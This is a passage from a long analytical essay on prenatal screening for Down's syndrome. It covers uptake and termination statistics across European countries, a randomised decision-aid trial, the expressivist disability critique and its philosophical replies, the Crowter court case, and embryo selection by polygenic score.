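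This explanation doesn't fit Iceland well. Halle, Fjose and colleagues, in *Use of pregnancy ultrasound before the 19th week scan*, surveyed 1,111 pregnant women there in 2009–2011 and found that 78% had the early screening, more than twice the Dutch rate. Yet Iceland had versions of both features that supposedly kept Dutch uptake low, since the test cost about €93 and, under the guidelines, staff were supposed to ask first whether a woman wanted information about it. The fee was smaller than the Dutch one, and the women who answered the survey were mostly well educated, but neither difference seems large enough to account for the gap.

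Uptake also varied greatly within Iceland. Gottfreðsdóttir, in *Er fæðingartíðni barna með Downs að lækka*, cites a 2013 thesis that found uptake of 80% in Reykjavik, 70% in Akureyri and 29% in Akranes, although all three towns share a law and national guidelines. In Halle and colleagues' survey, 83% of women who first saw a private gynaecologist had screening, compared with 71% of those who first saw a midwife, but women who already want screening may be the ones who go to a gynaecologist. Access, local custom and the person a woman sees first may matter as much as the official terms of the offer.

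### Dutch figures after the cell-free DNA test

The Netherlands later removed its fee for the cell-free DNA test, which provides better evidence about the effect of price than a comparison of countries. It began offering the test to women at higher risk in 2014 and to all pregnant women in 2017. Women who took it as a first test paid €175, according to *Performance of non‐invasive prenatal testing in vanishing‐twin and multiple pregnancies*. The test became free on 1 April 2023.

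| Year | Uptake of the cell-free DNA test |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 51.2% |
| 2021 | 55.1% |
| 2022 | 57.8% |
| 2023 | 67.8% |
| 2024 | 73.5% |

The figures come from IQ Health's *Monitor 2024*, which covers about 171,000 pregnancies in its latest year. Uptake was about 73% in 2024, nine percentage points higher than if it had kept rising at its earlier pace of about three points a year. IQ Health reports that the increase was greatest among younger women and suggests the free test may be a reason. But until April 2023 women also had to join a scientific study to have the test, so some of the rise may have come from dropping that requirement.

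In *Informed choice of pregnant women regarding noninvasive prenatal testing in Korea*, half of the women who declined the test did so because it was expensive. It cost about $450, and insurance did not cover it.

*Prenatal screening and pregnancy outcome* (updated June 2026), from the regional registry EUROCAT Northern Netherlands, covers 526 cases of Down's syndrome from 2010 to 2024. Doctors diagnosed 60% of cases before birth in 2010–2013, when the combined test was the main screening test, and 64% in 2014–2017. They diagnosed 81% before birth in 2018–2024, when every woman could have the cell-free DNA test as her first screening test.

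The registry's termination rates vary a great deal with the group of pregnancies counted.

| Pregnancies with Down's syndrome | Share ending in termination |
|---|---|
| All registered cases | 53% |
| Diagnosed before birth | 74% |
| Diagnosed after a positive screening test | 86% |
| Diagnosed after an abnormal ultrasound finding | 58% |

A campaigner could correctly quote either 53% or 86% for the same region and years. The last two rows probably differ partly because women who already think they might end an affected pregnancy are more likely to choose screening. A woman who declined it may learn of the condition only from a scan done for another reason. Some scans also find the condition later in pregnancy, when termination may be harder to contemplate.

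The same records show that national uptake is only a rough guide to the fall in births of children with Down's syndrome, which is a weakness in the earlier example with 30% uptake. In the wider region, only 21% of women had screening for the three chromosomal conditions in 2015, yet doctors were already diagnosing most cases of Down's syndrome before birth. Affected pregnancies are concentrated among older women, who were more likely to have tests, and ultrasound finds others. *Older mothers and increased impact of prenatal screening* estimates that prenatal testing reduced Dutch births of children with Down's syndrome by 29% in 2000 and by 45% in 2010, the latter more than double the 21% reduction in the example.

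The share of Dutch babies with the condition hardly changed in that period, averaging 13.6 per 10,000 live births from 2000 to 2013. Mothers were getting older, so more pregnancies were affected, and the extra terminations roughly offset the increase. The effect of screening therefore can't be seen from birth figures alone.

### Did the new test make termination more common?

The cell-free DNA test has produced another misleading comparison. The review *The implementation and impact of non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) for Down's syndrome* pools seven studies and estimates that 69% of women ended the pregnancy after a higher-chance result for Down's syndrome from the new test, with a plausible range of 52% to 82%. The review's only comparable study from before the new test found 10 terminations for Down's syndrome after 253 higher-chance results from the older blood-based screening, or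 4%.

The percentage of positive results followed by termination would have risen sharply with the new test even if no woman had changed her mind about Down's syndrome. Most higher-chance results from the older tests were false alarms, while most from the new test are correct, so a much larger share leads to a diagnosis. The rise from 4% to 69% therefore does not by itself show that the new test made women much more willing to end a pregnancy.

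Perrot, Bowman-Smart and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making for termination of pregnancy following non-invasive prenatal testing*, found no established link between the introduction of the test and termination rates in France, England or Germany. The pandemic, changes in abortion law and rising maternal age make any effect hard to detect. Germany also does not record births or terminations of pregnancies with Down's syndrome, according to *The debate on the German abortion law since the German reunification*, so its often-quoted termination rate of 90–95% after diagnosis is only an estimate.

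### Norway, Europe and the United States

*Impact of National Screening Programs on Down syndrome prevalence and outcomes* (2026) uses one of the longest data series, covering more than three million pregnancies in Norway from 1967 to 2021, with data on terminations from 1999. Between 1999 and 2021, the share of affected pregnancies diagnosed before birth rose from 18% to 70%, and the share ending in termination rose from 20% to 55%. The two 1999 figures cannot cover exactly the same pregnancies, because terminations following a diagnosis cannot outnumber diagnoses. Live births with Down's syndrome stayed at about 1 in 940, again because more pregnancies were affected.

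Throughout that period, about 80% of Norwegian women who received a prenatal diagnosis ended the pregnancy. If wider testing had mostly brought in women who would not consider a termination, the rate should have fallen. The women whom earlier programmes missed may have had much the same preferences as the women they reached. Or the newly tested women may have been less inclined to end a pregnancy, while attitudes in general became more favourable to termination.

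Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and several Down's syndrome organisations estimated that terminations reduced births of children with the condition across Europe by an average of 54% in 2011–2015. The reduction ranged from zero in Malta, which severely restricted abortion, to 83% in Spain. The same team had earlier estimated a 33% reduction in the United States. The researchers used statistical models to fill gaps in some countries' records, so the exact figures are uncertain, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the differences between countries.

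*Survey of prenatal screening policies in Europe for structural malformations* (Boyd, DeVigan and colleagues, 2008) gives older figures, from registers covering 1.13 million births in 12 countries in 2002–2004. Gottfreðsdóttir quotes it as finding that 68% of cases were diagnosed before birth and 88% of those pregnancies were terminated, which is about 60% of all affected pregnancies.

These differences are weaker evidence about the effect of defaults than they appear to be, because countries also differ in the price of tests, the law on abortion, religion, what doctors tell parents, and the schooling and support that a child with Down's syndrome would receive. Denmark, for example, differed from the Netherlands in price, in how midwives raised the subject and in how ordinary screening had become. In the American HIV trial, by contrast, researchers changed only the wording. Crombag and colleagues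 compared three countries, none of which tested women unless they refused, so their comparison cannot show what a true opt-out default would do.

Uptake ranged from under 30% to over 90% in neighbouring countries, while the termination rate after diagnosis varied less, from 74% in the northern Netherlands to about 80% in Norway and apparently about 95% in Denmark. A health service that changes its screening offer is therefore likely to affect whether women reach a diagnosis more than what they decide afterwards.

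### The claim about Iceland

In 2017 CBS News' *What kind of society do you want to live in?* reported that "close to 100 percent" of Icelandic women with a positive test for Down's syndrome ended the pregnancy. The claim spread widely, and people often restated it to say that Iceland had nearly eliminated Down's syndrome.

In Iceland, screening led to 38 diagnoses of Down's syndrome from 2007 to 2012, and all 38 pregnancies ended in termination. These figures come from a written answer that the health minister gave to parliament in its 2014–2015 session. Þroskahjálp's *Lög, reglur og framkvæmd varðandi fósturskimanir og fóstureyðingar* (2016), a letter to the minister from two disability organisations, quotes the answer.

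So the figure is accurate for women with a diagnosis in those six years but not for all women with a positive screening test, since 15–20% of them declined further testing, according to the Icelandic Ministry of Health's *Facts about Down syndrome and pre-natal screening in Iceland* (2017). The ministry also reports that two or three children with Down's syndrome were born each year. With about six terminations a year, and ignoring miscarriages, roughly 70% of affected pregnancies ended in termination, a smaller share than in Denmark.

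Thirty-eight cases are too few to establish a rate of 100%. If the true rate were 95%, as it seems to have been in Denmark, all 38 would still end in termination about one time in seven. In UNRIC's *Declining birth rates of children with Downs Syndrome in the Nordic countries* (2026), Ástríður Stefánsdóttir, an ethicist at the University of Iceland, similarly recommends looking at periods of about ten years because the population is so small. She does not dispute that few children with Down syndrome are born in Iceland.

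### What happened when women had more information

The best causal evidence about the offer comes from a randomised trial in the San Francisco Bay area, reported in *Effect of Enhanced Information, Values Clarification, and Removal of Financial Barriers* (Kuppermann, Pena and colleagues, 2014). The trial enrolled 744 pregnant women from hospitals and clinics between 2010 and 2012. The analysis covers 710 of them, because the other 34 lost the pregnancy before week 11, when testing first became available. Nearly half of the 710 had no more than a high school education, and about a third took part in Spanish.

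Half of the women received usual care. The others used an interactive computer guide that took 45 to 60 minutes. It described life with Down's syndrome from childhood onwards, explained each test, and gave each woman her chance of an affected pregnancy based on her age. It then asked what mattered to her and highlighted the testing plan that best fitted her answers. A narrator told her that having no tests, starting with screening and going straight to a diagnostic test were all reasonable. The study paid for any tests that her insurance did not cover.

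| | Guide and free tests | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Had an invasive test | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Had no testing | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| Knew the miscarriage risk of amniocentesis | 73.8% | 59.0% |
| Knew the chance of Down's syndrome at their age | 58.7% | 46.1% |
| Average knowledge score (out of 15) | 9.4 | 8.6 |

Invasive testing fell by half even though it had become free, which would normally increase its use. Some women in usual care probably had invasive tests they would have declined if they had understood them better. The result for having no testing is weaker. Kuppermann and colleagues report a significant difference, but they compare women who had no tests with women who had screening followed by an invasive test. The simple difference of five percentage points in the share of women who had no tests could be due to chance.

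The trial cannot separate the effects of the information, the questions about values, and the free tests, because the same women received all three. It did not measure terminations, and about 43% of eligible women declined to take part. It also took place before cell-free DNA testing was common, so many women were weighing what a test could tell them against a risk of miscarriage that a blood test does not carry. The two groups reported similar levels of regret and difficulty in deciding.

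The guide may also have influenced the women's choices. Of the 264 women who finished it and had complete records, 75% followed the plan it highlighted. The program may have correctly identified what they wanted, but marking a plan as the best match also implies a recommendation, and the trial had no group that used the guide without a highlighted plan.

Contie reports for the US National Institutes of Health that Kuppermann cautioned that the result "does not mean that women in general don't want testing". She thought it suggested that some women have tests without being clear about the implications.

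### Pressure or settled preference?

High uptake troubles some observers because it can be hard to refuse what everyone else accepts. In two Danish counties, only 2% of women declined screening in 2005. A Danish expert told Crombag and colleagues that the offer alone could put pressure on a woman. Cell-free DNA testing may increase that pressure, since a woman who declines can no longer cite a risk of miscarriage and may feel she has to give a more personal reason.

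Perrot and colleagues interviewed 58 health professionals in France, England and Germany, many of whom worried that women were making uninformed decisions. Some feared that women would end a pregnancy after a cell-free DNA result without waiting for a diagnostic test, or because they misunderstood Down's syndrome. These worries are reasonable, but the professionals relied partly on anecdotes and were describing other people's decisions.

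Evidence from women is more mixed. In Halle and colleagues' Icelandic survey, half of the women who had screening said it was "self-evident" that they would have it. Fewer than 5% gave a doctor's advice as a main reason, and fewer than 4% a midwife's. Three quarters said they and their partner had agreed on it. Most were satisfied with what they had learned about the screening itself but less so with the information about its risks and drawbacks. Halle and colleagues question whether most of them had made an informed choice.

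Women may also accept screening because they want it. *Non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT)*, a paper on whether such testing has become too routine, cites Dutch studies in which most women felt free to choose and made informed decisions by the researchers' measure. In Iceland, 92% of screened women described the experience as positive. Just over half of the women who declined cited their values and beliefs. About 17% of Danish women with a higher-chance result turned down the invasive test, which would be surprising if women simply went along with each step of the programme.

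"Self-evident" could describe the choice of a woman who has long known that she would want the test, or of one who has never imagined refusing it. Neither needs to deliberate, and satisfaction surveys will not distinguish them, because both may be content. *Does an educational video for aneuploidy screening improve informed choice*, a randomised trial, concludes that a video could help women make informed choices but would still leave room for them to deliberate more.

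A more telling check is whether women choose differently when they learn more and hear that refusing is reasonable. In the California trial, about 74% of the women who used the guide still had some testing, compared with 80% of the others. Most women therefore seem to have had a settled wish for some testing. Their decisions about invasive tests were less settled, since about six more women in every hundred had one under usual care than with the guide.

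## The expressivist critique of prenatal screening

Even if every pregnant woman understood the tests and chose freely, one complaint about prenatal screening would remain. It comes from people who live with the conditions that the tests look for. They object that when a society pays to find these conditions before birth, it shows what it thinks of those who already have them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, a critic of this argument, named it the "expressivist objection" in 1996. Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, divides it into two premises:

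1. Using or providing tests to select against disability expresses a negative judgement about disabled people, such as that their lives are worth less than other people's.
2. Expressing that judgement wrongs them.

The expressivist critique must show both that screening expresses something insulting about disabled people and that this insult wrongs someone. Without the first claim, disabled people have no insult to complain of, and without the second, the insult gives a health service little reason to change what it does.

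### The argument from Asch, Parens and Wendell

The feminist philosopher Susan Wendell wrote in 1996 that widespread selective abortion sends disabled people the message "we do not want any more like you". *Hostile environments?* (Burke, 2021) quotes her alongside Adrienne Asch, who developed the argument with fellow bioethicist Erik Parens. Asch and Parens describe a woman who is glad to be pregnant until a test shows that the fetus has Down's syndrome. She ends the pregnancy because of this one fact, knowing nothing else about the child it would become. They think disabled people meet the same attitude all their lives, from people who notice an impairment and look no further. Asch compared this attitude to that of a professor who dismisses a student because of her appearance.

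The expressivist critique does not require opposition to abortion. Asch objected to ending a wanted pregnancy because of a single trait, not to abortion itself. Burke, who has a disabled child, supports a woman's right to choose but thinks a diagnosis of Down's syndrome is not by itself enough reason to end an otherwise wanted pregnancy. She admits that these two positions are hard to reconcile in practice.

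The expressivist critique rarely ends in a call for a ban. Sparrow (2008), in *Genes, identity, and the "expressivist critique"*, finds its usual conclusion surprisingly mild for such a grave accusation. Its supporters mostly ask that parents hear from people who have the condition, or who care for someone with it, before they decide. Sparrow suspects that the real grievance is about power, because people without disabilities decide which screening programmes to fund, while the people who feel threatened by those programmes have little say.

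### What does a parent's choice express?

Buchanan replied that a decision expresses a judgement only if nobody could make that decision, or make it rationally, without holding the judgement. Parents may end an affected pregnancy because they fear for their marriage, or because they do not want a child to face a life with few opportunities, and still regard disabled people as their equals. Similarly, a couple who end a fourth pregnancy because they wanted only three children are not expressing a low opinion of fourth children.

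Buchanan's test is too demanding. Jayaram (2022), in *Expecting Equality*, points out that someone who urges gay people to have conversion therapy may want to spare them discrimination. By this test, the advice would then express nothing against gay people. Magnusson adds that parents' actual reasons matter more than the reasons they could have had. A man who misses his uncle's birthday because he can't stand his uncle has slighted him, even though he could have missed it for a good reason, such as illness.

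The bioethicist Søren Holm argues that people do not fully control what their actions express. An artist might burn a country's flag to make a point about "post-modern nationalism", but its citizens could reasonably see an attack on their country. Holm thinks disabled people may likewise reasonably infer contempt from selective abortion, whatever the parents intended.

The comparison between selective abortion and flag burning is weaker than it looks, because ending a pregnancy lacks the settled public meaning of burning a flag. In *Expressed Ableism*, Campbell and Stramondo (2023) distinguish three meanings of "express". If it means deliberately communicating, almost no parents do it. If it means revealing an attitude, some do, such as a parent who worries that a child with Down's syndrome would not fit in at the country club. But then the attitude itself deserves the criticism, and it would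 be no better if the parent had hidden it. If it means that the act has a disrespectful social meaning of its own, Campbell and Stramondo doubt that it does, because so many people defend selective abortion by pointing to innocent motives, a defence that does not entirely work for a slur or a vulgar gesture.

Buchanan's other reply is that people can devalue a disability without devaluing anyone who has it. Oncologists want less cancer because they care about people with cancer. Sparrow sets out a series of cases that strengthens this reply. Almost everyone would approve of surgery to prevent a disability in a newborn. The same surgery could be done a few weeks earlier, in the womb. A gene therapy might one day achieve the same result in an embryo, and so might choosing a different embryo. Every case ends with a child who doesn't have the disability, so anyone who welcomes the surgery but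 condemns the selection has to explain why selection is different.

Defenders of the critique answer that chemotherapy leaves the patient alive, while selection means that a different child is born, or none. They add that a condition can be part of who someone is, as many Deaf people say of deafness. Magnusson also objects that Buchanan assumes disability makes a life worse, a view that Barnes and supporters of the social model dispute for many conditions.

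The appeal to identity creates a problem for the critics, however. To argue that rejecting Down's syndrome means rejecting people with Down's syndrome, they have to treat the syndrome as central to who those people are, but the disability movement has long insisted that a person is more than an impairment. Jayaram responds that other people can impose an identity. If parents screened out future bald men, living bald men could object even if they had never thought of themselves as a group. Their complaint would be stronger if society already judged men by their hair.

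This explains why disabled people may feel targeted, but it does not show what a particular couple thinks. The first premise, when applied to individual parents, is true only of those who look down on disabled people.

### From parents to programmes

Nancy Press moved the argument from the choices women make to the choices they are offered. Governments fund tests for Down's syndrome because they expect many parents to want to avoid it. They do not fund tests for eye colour, or tests to help parents have children with "particularly shapely elbows", as Sparrow puts it. Any public programme therefore involves an official view about which conditions are worth detecting.

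Magnusson thinks this answers Buchanan, because it is harder to attribute a variety of motives to an institution than to a couple. That is only partly right, because a national programme involves many more people than a couple's decision does, and they can have different motives. A minister may want to save money, while midwives want fewer women to have needless amniocentesis, and many women simply ask for the test.

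The expressivist critique is stronger when applied to institutions, because they write their reasons down. Burke cites the geneticist Julia Bell, who listed "the burden likely to rest on the Welfare state" among the concerns behind prenatal diagnosis. Health economists still compare the price of a screening test with the cost of caring for the people whose births it would prevent. The American panel that settled on amniocentesis from a maternal age of 35 made the same comparison. A person with Down's syndrome who reads such a calculation can see that the planners counted her as a cost.

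By the same reasoning, programmes differ in what they express. England's standards appeal to informed choice, so they contain much less for critics to quote. A critic can suspect that the real purpose is to save money, but would need evidence from the programme's history or budget to show it.

### Does the message wrong anyone?

The bioethicist Timothy Murphy grants that selection may be hurtful but denies that this justifies restricting it. He argues that disabled people can still form relationships, study and travel, no matter how many parents use prenatal diagnosis. Legal protection for disabled people also grew over the same decades as testing. Magnusson answers that one person can wrong another without causing losses of this kind, and that Murphy considers parents' decisions but overlooks the state's.

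Magnusson also rejects two easier explanations of the wrong. The first is that screening stereotypes disabled people, as Asch's professor stereotypes the student. The student loses something, but living disabled people don't lose jobs or school places when a clinic offers a test. The second is that screening causes offence. Preventing offence is a controversial reason for state action, and "offence" is too weak a word for those who see screening as eugenics.

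His own explanation comes from *relational egalitarianism*, the view that equality is mainly about people's standing towards one another and less about who owns what. On this view, a state must treat all its citizens as equals, and they must be able to see that it does. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, whose theory of law he draws on, discuss racially segregated public washrooms. Even if the washrooms for each race had been equally good, and the legislators had felt no malice and only wanted white votes, the law would still have marked some citizens as unfit to share a room with others.

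Magnusson then imagines a government that adds a test for achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism, to ordinary maternity care. The condition can cause sleep apnoea and ear infections, but most of the disadvantages come from stigma and poor accommodation, and many people with dwarfism are proud of it. The government therefore can't plausibly claim to be protecting their welfare. People would naturally infer that it thinks society would be better with fewer people with dwarfism, who could object to that message even if the programme did them no other harm. Magnusson adds that such messages can damage self-respect, which people need to pursue anything else.

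The example depends heavily on the programme's purpose. Magnusson concedes in a note that a test offered to help parents prepare would be less suspect. But a laboratory runs the same test for a woman who wants to prepare as for one who would end the pregnancy, and a service that leaves the decision to women serves both.

Magnusson also accepts that parents' interests may outweigh the insult for a condition such as Tay-Sachs disease. Parents have a legitimate interest in a close relationship with their child over many years, and Tay-Sachs can make that impossible by giving the child a short life of great suffering. Where a condition's disadvantages are minor or mostly social, he would have the state stop supporting the test and spend the money on removing the disadvantages. Most conditions, including intellectual disabilities, fall in between, and he leaves open how a health service should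 decide about them.

### Severity and cost

Jayaram proposes drawing this line by asking what motive a "reasonable person" would see behind an action, knowing how similar people and institutions have treated disabled people in the past. He thinks such a person would usually see parents as worried about the money, time and effort that a disabled child requires. That is a judgement about what the parents can take on, and it implies nothing about whether living disabled people deserve support.

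A government is in a different position because it can change how much a disabled child costs the family. Jayaram compares American policy with India's when the Indian government did little to stop parents aborting girls. Girls were expensive for parents partly because the state had failed to secure equal opportunities for women, so it could not cite the expense as an innocent reason to allow the practice. He argues that the US government does the same when it allows selection against conditions whose costs it could largely remove. The implied message is that society need not pay more to support a disabled person when there is a cheaper non-disabled alternative. Employers already act on that attitude, he says, and only 33% of working-age disabled Americans have jobs, compared with 77% of others.

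He finds no such message when a condition is so severe that no government could equalise the costs. He puts cystic fibrosis in this group, citing health care costs of nearly $3,000 a month, two to three hours of treatment a day and an average life of 47 years. He calls Down's syndrome "less severe", with out-of-pocket expenses of $84 a month and a life expectancy of about 65. The two dollar figures are not comparable, because the first is the total cost of care for a severe case and the second is what families pay themselves. A new drug can also move a condition from one group to the other.

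Jayaram concludes that governments have a strong reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to stop allowing screening and termination for less severe conditions. This goes well beyond what Asch wanted. It also depends on his claim that parents have no right to information about the fetus, which he infers from the government's power to regulate testing. But governments also regulate marriage and voting without denying that people have a right to them. If a state withdrew the test and still failed to support disabled children, parents would bear the consequences of that failure, and the only benefit to disabled people would be the removal of the insult.

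### What disabled people and their families think

Philosophers have mostly argued about what disabled people could reasonably feel, but Boardman and Thomas (2022), in *Expressivist objections to prenatal screening and testing*, analyse 84 British interviews from 2017 to 2019. Sixty-two were with people with genetic conditions such as cystic fibrosis, haemophilia and thalassaemia, or with their relatives. The other 22 were with parents of children with Down's syndrome. The interviewers did not ask about the expressivist objection, but many interviewees raised some version of it themselves.

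Harriet, a 21-year-old woman with type II spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, said that nothing tells a person "you were a mistake, you shouldn't be here!" more than a screening programme. Lucas, who has the same condition, thought selective abortion reflected the same habit as strangers who notice his wheelchair before anything else about him. Parents of children with Down's syndrome complained less about the tests than about leaflets and slides that described their children as a list of medical problems.

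Others wanted their own condition to disappear. Aman, who is 50 and has beta-thalassaemia, spends days in bed before each blood transfusion and thought "people should be forced to stop perpetuating this illness". Althaia, who also has thalassaemia, had tests to make sure she would not pass it on, and called a future without it "the greatest gift we can give" to her descendants. Niall developed late-onset spinal muscular atrophy in his forties and lost his job on the railways. He called it a cruel disease that doctors should stop.

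Boardman and Thomas found that people were more likely to share the critique if their condition was stable and present since childhood, because they tended to see it as part of themselves. Those whose condition brought pain, decline or intensive treatment more often saw it as an illness separate from who they were. Stigma could also lead people to support screening. Nyasia, a 20-year-old with thalassaemia, favoured it because of the shame attached to the condition in her community, and said little about the physical effects. Her support for screening is therefore awkward evidence for it, since she might have changed her mind if there had been less prejudice.

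Most participants supported the availability of screening, including most of those who criticised it. The study can't show how common each view is, because many participants were recruited through charities and patient registries. For Down's syndrome, it includes only parents. Even so, it is evidence against speaking for disabled people as if they all agreed about screening. It also lends some support to Magnusson's view that the critique is stronger for some conditions than for others, though participants' views did not divide by diagnosis alone.

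### Heidi Crowter's case

Britain's courts have considered a legal version of the argument. The Abortion Act limits most abortions to the first 24 weeks of pregnancy, but allows termination at any stage if two doctors believe there is a substantial risk that the child would be "seriously handicapped". Heidi Crowter, who has Down's syndrome, and Máire Lea-Wilson, whose young son Aidan has it, asked the courts to declare this exception incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The High Court dismissed their claim in September 2021, in *Crowter and Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*.

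On appeal, Crowter's lawyers relied on article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. They argued that private life includes a disabled person's sense of identity and self-worth, and that the law interferes with it by conveying that disabled lives matter less. In *Crowter and Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2022), three Court of Appeal judges unanimously rejected this argument. They accepted that many disabled people would be upset by the law and might see it as implying that their lives have less value, but held that this perception alone did not interfere with their rights. Even if it had, they said, Parliament had wide latitude to balance the interests involved.

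The ruling doesn't settle the moral argument, and Lord Justice Underhill stressed that he was deciding only a point of law. The judges asked whether a perceived message breached a right. Campbell and Stramondo hold that a perceived message that is likely to do harm can be a moral reason against an act, even if those who perceive the message are mistaken. Both positions can be correct, because courts cannot enforce many moral reasons.

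Bliecke (2023) reports that in May 2023 Crowter's legal team announced they would take the case to the European Court of Human Rights. It is unclear whether the court has since considered the case. JURIST's *European Court of Human Rights finds Poland court violated woman's privacy rights* (2023) reports that later that year the same court ruled, by five votes to two, for a woman who had to leave Poland to end a pregnancy affected by Down's syndrome. She too had relied on her right to private life.

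### The case for reproductive choice

A pregnant woman has more at stake than anyone who might see a message in her decision. She goes through the pregnancy and birth and usually does much of the caring afterwards, possibly for the rest of her life. Withholding a test so that others do not feel insulted would use her pregnancy to make a public statement about equality. Lady Justice Thirlwall emphasised in *Crowter* that, within the law, the decision to have an abortion belongs to the woman.

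The historian Ilana Löwy defends prenatal diagnosis as a way for women to manage a risk that falls mainly on them. She doubts that families can count on public support when governments are short of money. Burke objects that Löwy treats a disabled child only as a drain on its mother and leaves out what parents of disabled children say. The objection is fair, but it does not remove the risk. A woman with two other children and an insecure job has to decide based on the help she can get now.

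Restrictions could also backfire. The philosopher Jeff McMahan worries that people who think they are likely to have a disabled child would stop having children if they could not test. That would harm them and could prevent the births of children with good lives, including disabled ones. Women with money could buy a test privately or travel, as the Polish case shows, so a restriction would mainly affect those who could not afford to. It would also deny information to women who intend to continue the pregnancy and want to prepare for a baby who may need heart surgery.

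A government accused of devaluing people with Down's syndrome can respond without banning screening. It can improve schooling for people with the condition, correct its leaflets and include them on the committees that run screening. Under a ban, a woman who learned of the diagnosis only at the birth could no longer decide whether to continue the pregnancy. This is a strong reason against bans, and Asch, who wanted to change how professionals talk about disability without limiting parents' options, would have agreed.

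A right to choose does not entitle health services to present the choice however they like, or require them to pay for every test. Most of what the critique's supporters ask for would give women better information about their options without reducing them.

### Lists, cut-offs and defaults

The list of target conditions comes closer to a statement about people than any other setting in a screening programme, because it names them. Braun (2022), in *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide*, reports an argument that limiting prenatal tests to "severe" conditions sends a negative message to everyone who has one. This is a problem for Magnusson and Jayaram. If the state dropped the tests for milder conditions, it would have a shorter list but also an official view of which lives are hard enough to avoid. People with cystic fibrosis might well find that more insulting than a long list.

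The English list groups Down's syndrome with Edwards' and Patau's syndromes, though babies with Edwards' or Patau's rarely survive for long. Parents in Boardman and Thomas's study stressed how different these conditions are. The service could partly address this objection by letting women choose which of the conditions the cell-free DNA test looks for, as it already does with the combined test.

A risk cut-off expresses much less, because a service can move it without anyone thinking worse of Down's syndrome. A critic could still calculate how bad the cut-off implies the birth of an affected child is. But that implied weight can change without anyone changing their mind, as England's did when the quoted risk of miscarriage fell. The weight is a good reason to ask a service to justify its cut-off, but poor evidence of what anyone there believes. The exception is a cut-off that planners derived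 from the money saved by preventing births, because the planners themselves judged how bad those births would be.

Experiments have found that people take defaults as recommendations. If staff carry out a prenatal test unless the woman declines, she would probably conclude that the service wants her to look for the condition, and disabled people could draw the same conclusion. But an opt-out test is not insulting in itself. When hospitals test pregnant women for HIV by default, few people would infer contempt for those who have the virus, because the result leads to treatment. Recommending a test for Down's syndrome has a different meaning because the result leads mainly to a decision about whether to continue the pregnancy.

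Campbell and Stramondo open their paper with a much cruder default. Rebecca Cokley, an American disability advocate with achondroplasia, was having a caesarean when the anaesthetist asked her obstetrician, "we are going to go ahead and tie her tubes, right?" Everyone else in the room refused at once, but the remark still hurt because the anaesthetist had assumed that a woman with dwarfism should have no more children.

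Offering everyone the same test does not make a service neutral about the condition it tests for. A more neutral service would let parents learn anything the genome can reveal, medical or not. Braun notes that some supporters of the critique favour this because the state would then express no view about which children parents should have. *An Expressivist Disability Critique of the Expansion of Prenatal Genomics* (2021) argues instead that the move towards routine sequencing itself expresses negative messages about disabled people. Jayaram's reasoning also counts against calling the offer neutral, since a government that declines to regulate a practice has still made a choice.

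An unlimited offer has practical drawbacks as well. Burke points out that cell-free DNA tests for very rare conditions are much less reliable than those for Down's syndrome, so women would get more false alarms. The offer could make the state's list of conditions less conspicuous, but laboratories would still rank conditions when they decided which findings to report first and how to describe them.

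Some settings are not deliberate choices. A hospital may inherit a cut-off from an old form, or a developer may leave a classifier at 0.5 because that was the software's default. Such a setting expresses very little in any of the three senses that Campbell and Stramondo distinguish. Nobody is using it to communicate, it reveals no belief about disabled people, and a number inside a program lacks the public associations that could give it a social meaning.

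A default setting can still do harm, because people react to what they perceive. If a tool for fetal scans flagged Down's syndrome far more readily than other conditions of similar seriousness, people with the syndrome might reasonably assume this was intentional. Campbell and Stramondo would count the resulting distress or stigma as a reason to change the setting, even if the assumption was false.

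Jayaram compares a government that tolerates selection to an employer who offers no maternity leave and knows that this keeps women away. An observer could reasonably infer that the employer welcomes the result. Similarly, once a hospital learns how its software treats Down's syndrome and leaves the setting unchanged, it has adopted that setting, and disabled people can hold the hospital responsible for what the setting implies.

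### Ranking embryos by polygenic score

The critique is harder to apply to polygenic scores, because they can rank embryos without reference to any particular condition. These scores add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to estimate a person's tendency towards a disease or trait. Munday and Savulescu (2021), in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, describe how fertility clinics can apply them to IVF embryos. The American company Genomic Prediction was already selling such tests in 2021.

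The expressivist critique still applies to screening for a single disease. In one study of families affected by type 1 diabetes, choosing the sibling with the lowest genetic risk score out of five cut the chance of picking someone with the disease by 72% compared with a random choice. People with diabetes are an identifiable group who could take offence, though many would probably see diabetes as an illness rather than part of who they are.

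Intelligence is different because everybody falls somewhere on the scale. Sparrow distinguishes two messages people find in selection. The first is that it would have been better if a person had never been born, and the second is that people without a disability are superior. The first largely disappears when parents implant the embryo with the highest score, because they need not think the others would have had bad lives. The second becomes much broader because, if higher is always better, the comparison concerns nearly everyone. Most of the people it ranks lower have no disability and belong to no group that could complain together.

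Setting a cut-off score again defines a group of people. Doctors generally define intellectual disability as an IQ of 70 or below, which is two standard deviations below the average and covers about 2.3% of people. Genomic Prediction sold its test as a way to avoid intellectual disability but set its cut-off at a predicted IQ of 75. About 4.8% of people score below 75, so the company's cut-off covered roughly twice as many people as the medical one.

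The prediction was also far too weak to support the label. The best score at the time explained 7–10% of the variation in IQ. Since IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, calibrated predictions from such a score would have a standard deviation of less than 5. A prediction of 75 would then be more than five standard deviations below average, and almost no embryo would receive one. A test that flagged embryos more often than that must have been picking out unusually low scores, and most of those embryos would not have become people with an intellectual disability. Calling the result a risk of "intellectual disability" gave parents a medical reason to reject an embryo, even though the score provided little evidence of that risk.

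Some companies combine several scores into one. Genomic Prediction's researchers described an index of eleven conditions, weighted by how common each is and by its effect on *quality-adjusted life years*. This measure counts a year with a health condition as worth less than a year in full health. Parents who see only the final ranking don't learn which condition moved an embryo down. But to build the index, somebody had to put a number on how much worse each condition makes a life, the kind of judgement Asch and Barnes dispute, so the critique applies better here to the weights than to the parents.

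The weights also cannot capture everything parents might value. Higher genetic scores for schizophrenia are associated with greater creativity, and higher scores for intelligence with a greater chance of autism. Choosing an embryo for one trait therefore means accepting changes in other traits, including ones that some people prize and others want to avoid.

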